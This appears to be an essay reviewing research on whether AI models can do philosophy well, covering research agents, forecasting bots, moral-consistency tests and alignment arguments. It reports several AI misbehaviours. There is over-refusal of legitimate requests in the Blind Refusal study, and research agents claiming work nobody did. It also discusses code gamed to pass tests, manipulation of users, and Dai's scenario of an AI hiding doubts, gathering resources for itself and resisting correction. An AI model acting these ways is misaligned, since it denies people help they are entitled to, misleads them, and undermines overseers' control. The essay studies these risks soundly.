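Larger tests also point to weak research judgment. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine agents on unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Each agent wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. Kirgis and colleagues also found poor judgment but no significant cheating of this kind, so dishonesty doesn't seem to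 be an unavoidable part of AI research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. The agents had a numerical target and could easily check their ideas by running experiments, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain why they struggled to come up with new ones.

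### Code that passes and code that people want

A computer can test software, unlike a philosophical argument, but the tests can miss poor judgment. Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. An AI could fix how the program handles text, or it could add a special rule for each name in the tests. Both versions would pass, but only the first would satisfy the maintainers, who will have to work with the code for years.

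A better test would be to ask maintainers whether they would merge each change into the project. Researchers could also run tests on the same changes to find out whether models are worse at design than at passing tests.

A coding task can be hard even when its answer can be checked, though. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by OpenAI's own figures, its agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

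Maintainers' approval is a human judgment, like the expert ratings used to test models on philosophy, and it takes time. A study reported by Ars Technica and cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that human review was absorbing the efficiency gains from AI coding agents, so more code didn't lead to more finished software. Philosophy could face the same bottleneck if models produced arguments faster than people could assess them. Maintainers who accept a bad design find out later, when the next feature takes twice as long to build, but the editors of a philosophy journal may never learn that they accepted a bad argument.

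### Creative writing

Readers' reactions are a large part of what makes a story good, so creative writing has feedback that philosophy lacks. Preference training uses this feedback directly when people choose between two pieces of a model's prose. We might therefore expect models to write well by default.

A blind comparison from 2025 suggests that AI's success at imitating literary authors depended on extra training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had writers from graduate creative writing programmes and leading AI models write short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the models were only prompted, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers' verdicts were mixed. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. After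 that, the experts preferred the AI's passages, by a wide margin for style and a smaller one for quality.

Training to please ordinary users had apparently not given these models the taste of expert readers, but training on a fairly small amount of the right material did. The models are old now, and newer ones may not need the extra training. Even so, the result transfers poorly to philosophy. A developer can train a model to match a novelist's complete works, but nobody knows whose works would teach it the right view of consciousness. Training a model on Dennett's books made it sound like Dennett, but imitating a philosopher isn't the goal of philosophy.

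### Proving theorems and choosing what to prove

Mathematics includes both work with checkable results and work that depends on judgment. AI systems have solved important open problems, and a computer can check the proofs. But someone had already chosen the concepts, stated each problem and persuaded others that it mattered.

Choosing concepts is harder to check. Leonhard Euler noticed in the eighteenth century that for many solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives

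8 − 12 + 6 = 2

A square picture frame with mitred corners and a rectangular cross-section gives

16 − 32 + 16 = 0

Mathematicians dealt with the picture frame, an exception to Euler's formula, by counting holes. For a solid with *h* holes like the frame's, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2 − 2*h*. This was better than saying that Euler was wrong or that a picture frame isn't the kind of solid he meant, because it made the exception part of a general theory of surfaces. A proof checker could have verified theorems about any of these definitions, but it couldn't have shown which one to adopt.

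The episode closely resembles philosophers' attempts to define knowledge after Gettier. It also shows how mathematicians eventually get feedback on their concepts, because a good definition shortens many proofs and leads to theorems nobody expected. A model could practise using this feedback, for example by inventing definitions and measuring how much they simplify a library of existing proofs. Philosophers also like concepts that simplify a subject, but they have no library of settled results to measure the improvement against.

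### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules a player has to work out, is a good example of progress on verifiable tasks. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The games are new to the model, but each one has fixed rules and responds at once to every move, so it meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

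There is less evidence that the gap is *growing*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan point to the two rejected papers from a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three worked on, but one experiment in one summer can't show a trend. They plan to repeat it regularly with newer models, which would show whether the gap is growing.

Some AI researchers argue that tasks that allow quick checks along the way are inherently easier for models, which is a plausible explanation for a gap. Suppose a solution requires twenty choices, and each attempt at a choice has a 50% chance of being right. A model that can check every choice as it goes will need about 40 attempts in all. If it can check only the finished solution, it will get all twenty right about once in a million tries (2²⁰).

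Real problems are rarely so extreme, because a good thinker can often tell that a step looks wrong. Still, the argument gives a reason to expect trouble in philosophy even with more training data. A model revising a theory of justice can check that the new version is consistent, but it can't test whether that version is closer to the truth.

The pattern has been hard to confirm, though. Across a set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, ease of checking and similar properties barely predicted which tasks models did better on than human completion times would suggest. Nearly all of those tasks can be graded automatically, so they may be too alike for the effect to show.

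Forecasting is a more interesting exception. A bot predicting an election gets no feedback while it works, and the result arrives weeks later, too late for it to revise its forecast. Yet bots have roughly caught up with professional forecasters. So AI can reach a high standard of judgment on tasks that offer no checks along the way, at least when someone scores the answers afterwards.

### What scoring did for the forecasters

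The bots' success could mean that good judgment comes with general capability, in which case AI may become good at philosophy too. Or their success could depend on the scores, which philosophy doesn't have.

Capability clearly played a part. The questions were about events that hadn't happened yet, so no bot could have memorised the answers. In spring 2026 Metaculus also ran 65 of its own bots with the same simple prompt but different models, and the best one used a recent reasoning model, GPT-5.1.

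But these plain bots also show the limits of the capability explanation. One of them won the bot tournament in early 2025, and another came second in the next one, when the bots were losing to the professionals by 20 points. In spring 2026, when the bots nearly matched the professionals, none of the plain ones made the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, was a purpose-built system that ran several research tools in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus surveyed developers after the previous tournament and concluded that once everyone is using frontier models, "scaffolding choices make a much larger difference". Scaffolding is the software around a model that determines what it looks up, how often it tries and how its answers are combined. So general capability alone hasn't quite produced forecasting at the professionals' level.

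Because forecasts can be scored, developers can test a change to the scaffolding on old questions and keep it if the forecasts improve. Someone building an AI philosopher can make similar changes, such as having ten copies debate an issue before answering, but would have to ask experts whether the answers had improved.

Scores matter even more for choosing whom to trust. The "bot team" that nearly matched the professionals in summer 2026 contained only the ten best bots. A team of all 274 trailed by 12.08 points, according to Wilson. Some of the 274 ran on weaker models, so capability accounts for part of the difference. But nobody could have chosen the better team without knowing how the bots had done on other questions. In spring, for example, Metaculus picked its ten bots by their results on questions the professionals hadn't answered.

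The forecasting results are most encouraging for what Cotton-Barratt calls weak philosophical competence, which is reasoning about questions that have empirical answers nobody can practically test. Forecasters have a track record on similar questions that do resolve, so a developer could reasonably place some trust in their answers to the untestable ones. For questions such as whether an insect's suffering matters, no similar question ever resolves. If 274 AI systems gave their opinions on it, some might well be much wiser than the rest, and expert ratings of their arguments would help to weed out the worst, but we would have no results we could use to pick the ten worth listening to.

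## Whether models use the philosophical ability they have, and in time

An AI system could have excellent philosophical judgment and not use it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI systems to develop the ability eventually. He therefore worries more about disposition, meaning whether they actually reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

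Carlsmith is mainly interested in one part of philosophy, extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn what "honest" or "cruel" means from ordinary examples, and philosophers try to work out how such words apply to strange ones. AI systems will have to do this constantly because they will face decisions no human has faced. There may be no objectively correct way to do it. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Two people could start from the same values and extend them differently, and each might care a great deal that an AI did it her way, even if she couldn't describe how. He therefore calls the goal "human-like" philosophy and compares teaching it to bringing someone up in a culture.

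A system might predict exactly how people would apply a concept to new cases and still act differently, just as an anthropologist can predict what her hosts would find rude without feeling bound to avoid it.

### Manipulation

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ended up systematically manipulating humanity, but nobody has a good account of where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it's unclear whether an emotional speech does. People manage with a vague concept because even a parent or an advertiser has limited power to predict how someone will react, whereas a very capable AI system will be able to predict this much better.

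Suppose a woman asks such a system whether she should quit her job to look after her father. The system can predict that she will keep the job if it starts with her finances and quit if it starts with her father's loneliness. Everything it would say is true in either order. It has to start with one topic or another, and refusing to answer would also influence her. A friend giving the same advice wouldn't know which order led to which decision, so the friend could just say what she thought.

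The system could ask the woman how she would like it to advise her. Carlsmith gives three reasons why asking won't always work. Some cases may be too complicated for people to understand, such as an interaction involving a million bots and an elaborate data structure. Sometimes there won't be time to ask. And the question may raise the same problem, because her answer would depend on how it was worded. The experiments on trolley cases suggest that a philosophy degree wouldn't prevent this.

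The system therefore has to extend the concept of manipulation to cases that people can't assess, in a way they would approve of if they could assess them. Skill at predicting what people would approve of isn't enough, because a system that wanted her to keep her job could use the same skill to manipulate her more effectively.

Carlsmith would postpone much of the most delicate philosophy. Developers could first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't escape human control, then use it to help with harder questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space. He fears that questions about manipulation can't be postponed, because the researchers doing this work would be relying on AI systems that could already manipulate them.

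### Why philosophy may be harder to draw out

Carlsmith treats getting good philosophy from a capable model as one case of the wider problem of getting good conceptual research from it. He considers two reasons why good philosophy might be harder to get than other conceptual research. The first is that philosophy may be more specific to humans. Different alien species would probably converge on similar ways of arguing that a new technology is safe, because such arguments lead to predictions that turn out right or wrong, but they might not converge on our moral thinking about pigs. A model might therefore learn how to argue about safety from its other training, without learning how we think about pigs. But Carlsmith isn't sure why being specific to humans would make philosophical skill harder to draw out of a model. It could make it easier, because models learn from human writing and so have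 seen far more human moral reasoning than any other kind.

The second reason, which seems stronger, is that ethics lacks the kind of feedback that helped the forecasting bots. If developers can't tell how good a model's answer is, they also can't tell whether the model could have done better.

Carlsmith thinks developers can still make progress. They could collect examples of people extending a principle during a real decision, which may be more useful than most academic papers. They could also let models reflect on their own values in a contained setting and study what happens.

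### How much depends on it

Carlsmith also thinks people can exaggerate the importance of philosophy to AI safety. An AI doesn't need subtle reasoning to know that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. Societies keep functioning even though people disagree about whether a fetus is a person. When a case is so odd that nobody can say whether a concept applies, the answer often matters less. For example, someone who values life needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. An AI will also meet fewer strange cases if it treats honesty as a limit on its behaviour rather than something to maximise. When it is unsure, it can often ask. In his view, philosophical mistakes threaten humanity's whole future only when they lead humanity permanently down the wrong path.

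Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that even preventing extinction takes considerable ethical skill. An AI may have to choose among actions that all carry some risk of extinction, or weigh a tiny chance of an enormous disaster against a likely but ordinary harm, without ever facing an option that amounts to "kill everyone". Pascal's mugger is an example of how badly a simple rule can handle such choices. The two views are compatible, because obvious prohibitions are enough to identify a system that has turned against people, but a system trying to help them may need much finer judgment.

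### Knowing and doing

Lazar, a philosopher whose research group tests AI models, draws nearly the same distinction as Carlsmith. Analytical competence is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence is the disposition to act on them. He thinks leading models already have good analytical competence when they consider one case at a time. His group gave models 1,000 short descriptions of moral situations, then added distractions such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding conversation. The models picked out largely the same morally relevant facts with and without the distractions.

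Models did worse when their judgments had to be consistent with each other. Lazar and two colleagues wrote "ladders" of seven outcomes, each clearly better than the last. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving thousands. The models chose repeatedly between each outcome and an unrelated alternative. A model with stable values should choose the better outcomes at least as often as the worse ones. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model without assistant training scored 10%. So assistant training seems to have made models' values more coherent, though it might also distort them. Lazar cautions that these forced choices aren't meant to predict how models would act in the real world.

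*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tests more directly whether models act on their moral reasoning. The researchers used a model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair. Others were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose them, were applied unfairly, or deserved an exception. In one request, the user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

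The models gave usable help with 4.2% of the requests about fair rules and 24.6% of the others. In the remaining 75.4%, they refused or offered something else, such as sympathy or general information. Some requests called for dangerous knowledge, but even without those, the models failed to help 59.6% of the time. Yet they often discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. Combining the published percentages gives this breakdown of the answers about rules that didn't deserve it:

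| | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed whether the rule deserved obedience | 14.9% | 42.6% |
| Did not discuss it | 9.7% | 32.8% |

The models helped in about 26% of the answers that discussed the rule's standing and 23% of those that didn't, so their moral reasoning seems to have had little effect on whether they helped.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. An AI judge classified the answers, and human reviewers found that the judge too often credited models with such discussion, which could hide a real difference. Answers that defended the rule also count as discussing it, so the table doesn't show how often a model recognised an injustice and refused anyway. Some refusals may also have been sensible, because a model can't check a user's story. The judge found that about 70% of the unhelpful answers mentioned a separate harm, although Pattison and colleagues think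 that figure is too high.

The models differed widely. The GPT-5.4 versions helped with only 8 to 11% of the requests about bad rules, and turning on thinking in the main model made no real difference. Grok 4 helped with 58%, but also with a third of the requests to break fair rules. Claude and Gemini were better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Lazar blames training, arguing that models trained to obey rules themselves become too eager to make users obey rules. This is plausible, since the models varied so much and extra reasoning didn't help. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

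### How training can hide or bend an ability

Preference training can turn a mild human preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a familiar answer to a moral question and a better but stranger one, and judges prefer the familiar answer 70% of the time. If each round of training multiplied the odds of the familiar answer by 0.7 / 0.3, then after five rounds they would be

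(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

and users would see the better answer about once in 70 conversations. Real training is more complicated, but it can exaggerate a preference in much this way. If the judges like answers that agree with them, the same process will teach the model to agree.

At first, training may only hide the ability, so a user who asked for the strongest case against the usual view might still get the better answer. But a model that leaves out a good objection it could identify would get the same score as a model that can no longer identify it, so this training does nothing to preserve the underlying judgment. GPT-6 Astra tends to make new research questions sound familiar, which is a case of hiding, since it could still judge their novelty when asked directly.

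Safety training creates a different pressure, and developers have good reasons for it. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that we have little reason to think our moral beliefs are true, because natural selection shaped them for survival and reproduction. These arguments recommend drastic changes to human values. Dale and Saad say that an alignment approach that can't handle such arguments is incomplete, and that a system led astray by them is probably vulnerable to other failures. Carlsmith notes that an AI committed to honesty might reflect further, decide that honesty is misguided, and begin deceiving people.

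A developer could respond by teaching a model to evaluate these arguments well, or by training it to avoid their conclusions. Avoidance is much easier to measure, because the developer only has to count how often the model endorses something alarming. But training for avoidance would also teach the model to avoid good arguments with unpopular conclusions, such as Bentham's case for decriminalising homosexuality. Ordinary training can therefore penalise strange but correct answers, as human graders might on Adelstein's ladder, even when nobody involved thinks they are grading philosophy.

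### Dai's conflict between alignment and competence

Dai argues that the problem goes deeper than careless training, because being aligned with humans may itself conflict with being good at philosophy:

1. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there is an objective morality. Every theory faces serious objections, so a competent thinker should be uncertain.
2. Under some of the theories still in play, an AI shouldn't always serve human wishes. If there is an objective morality, the AI should follow it even when humans don't. If an agent's real values are those it would hold after ideal reflection, the AI's might differ from any human's.
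3. A philosophically competent AI should therefore have some doubt about whether alignment with humans is right.
4. Alignment training discourages reasoning that leads to this doubt, because the doubt can make the AI less aligned.
5. So alignment training can suppress or distort the AI's philosophical reasoning.

The argument assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its behaviour, which Dai thinks is true of current systems. Dai suggests that, as a result, the AI might adopt a strong form of moral anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral truths, because that fits most easily with being certain about serving humans. It might say it is uncertain about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might have doubts and hide them. Dai presents the argument as a recent realisation and is unsure how much weight to give it.

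One reply is that doubt needn't lead to disobedience. A judge can doubt that a law is just and still apply it, and an AI that is unsure about morality has a reason not to override people, since it might be the one that is wrong. If developers accepted an AI that was uncertain but restrained, they wouldn't need to train the uncertainty away. Dai anticipates part of this reply, and thinks that a person who is very unsure about morality should gather resources and keep her options open until she knows more. An AI in her position should apparently do the same for itself, which would be frightening. Dai also finds it hard to see why an AI that was wiser than people should accept their corrections. But it would have at least one good reason to accept them, because people can't yet tell a wise AI from a confident, mistaken one, and a wise AI would understand why they needed to keep control.

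A commenter suggested dividing the work so that one system researches philosophy without applying the results to itself, another uses those results to plan on people's behalf, and simple tools follow instructions. A participant in a related discussion expects aligned AI to be an assistant with no philosophical views that it wants to act on. Either arrangement would reduce the conflict, but the assistant would still need philosophical judgment. The woman deciding whether to leave her job is talking to the assistant, which can't send every sentence to a separate research system to check for manipulation.

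Developers could test part of Dai's argument by comparing a model before and after alignment training. They would ask both versions to rate arguments for and against objective morality, then ask how much an AI should doubt its own values. Dai's worry would look much more serious if the trained version had moved towards anti-realism without being given any new arguments, or if it expressed doubt about everyone's values except its own. The results on rule-breaking show only that training to obey may have wider effects on behaviour, not that it has changed what models believe about ethics.

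### A small lag in a fast world

Even if models eventually become good philosophers and use the skill well, they could do so too late. Suppose philosophy advances 80% as fast as technology. Over five years at the normal pace, it falls one year behind. If AI makes both ten times faster, five years bring 50 years of progress in technology and 40 in philosophy, so philosophy falls ten years behind. A LessWrong writer who leaned towards Williamson's view still worried about such a gap, and asked readers to imagine a world with the technology of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460.

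Nobody can really measure philosophical progress in years, but rapid change would also leave less time for each decision. Dai imagines an AI that is loyal to its user and has to decide quickly which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and whether to modify itself. The user may not be a philosopher, and the AI may not be able to predict what she would say after thinking for a long time.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to expect philosophy to progress quickly. Work on Newcomb's problem doesn't require physical tests the way a new drug does, so philosophy may avoid some of the delays that slow science. This is a good reason to expect many AI-written arguments, but judging them could still be slow.

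Companies also have more reason to automate science and programming than philosophy, because these bring in money directly. They would have an indirect reason to improve AI philosophy if poor philosophy began to hold up other work. Something like this may already be happening with everyday ethics. Lazar suspects that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded partly because its models could work out how to act responsibly in many situations. If so, customers are already paying for some practical judgment. But customers will notice within days if an agent deletes files it should have kept, whereas they may never notice if it has the wrong view of insects' suffering. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to improve some parts of philosophical competence much sooner than others.

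### Whether anyone would notice

The lag could do harm if AIs seem better at philosophy than they are. Dai argued this in a comment on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, answering the kind of optimist who thinks the lag would do little harm because nobody would trust an AI with important philosophical decisions if it were bad at philosophy. Almost nobody trusted the models of the time with philosophy, because they were so poor at it. But if later models seemed to improve more than they really had, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to talk those people out of it.

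For example, suppose a model is right about 90% of the moral questions that people can check and 60% of those they can't. People deciding for themselves would get 70% of the uncheckable questions right. If they trusted the model on these because of its record on the checkable questions, they would make ten more mistakes in every hundred.

Lazar's results show how such a false impression could arise. Most users ask a model about one dilemma at a time, and models do best on single dilemmas. A user would have to compare dozens of answers to discover that the values behind them are inconsistent. Experts would probably notice sooner, but they would have to persuade everyone else while the model kept giving thoughtful answers.

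Persuasive models would make this harder. In the same thread, Dai suggested training one copy of a model purely to persuade, then using the changes in its internal settings to find and remove manipulative techniques from another copy. This might work for flattery or emotional pressure. But clear explanations and well-chosen examples also persuade, so developers would need a way to remove the tricks without removing the good reasoning.

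### Keeping options open

Perhaps early AI systems don't need to be good at philosophy, as long as they mean well and know their limits. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* argued that advanced AI will be able to explore philosophy if it has the motive, so the priority now is to stop anyone from closing off that possibility or taking power away from humanity. Carlsmith similarly thinks we have to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole path.

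This plan requires much less of AI than solving ethics would, but in a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Dai pointed out that the systems would still have to realise both that they were bad at philosophy and what followed from it, such as that the world should slow down. Dai expects AI to lack this strategic judgment by default too, though it may be somewhat easier to fix. That seems right. A model can learn from history that confident moral opinions often look terrible a century later, without knowing which of today's opinions will. It would have more trouble telling whether its attempts to improve were working, because it too would have no known correct answers to check against.

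Keeping options open also requires judgment about which options matter. Suppose a company wants to run a billion copies of an AI that may be able to suffer, to develop new medicines. Running them may cause suffering that nobody can undo, but if the company waits, some patients will die who could have lived. An AI advising the company can't avoid the question by recommending caution, because those deaths are irreversible too. It has to estimate how likely the copies are to suffer and how much that suffering would matter compared with the patients' lives.

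Many decisions are easier than this. A modest system could favour small trials, ask people before doing anything permanent, and treat disagreement among careful thinkers as a reason to wait. Much of this is weak philosophical competence in Cotton-Barratt's sense. Developers could test for some of these habits by showing a model past decisions that people later regretted, without the outcomes, and checking whether it asks for more time.
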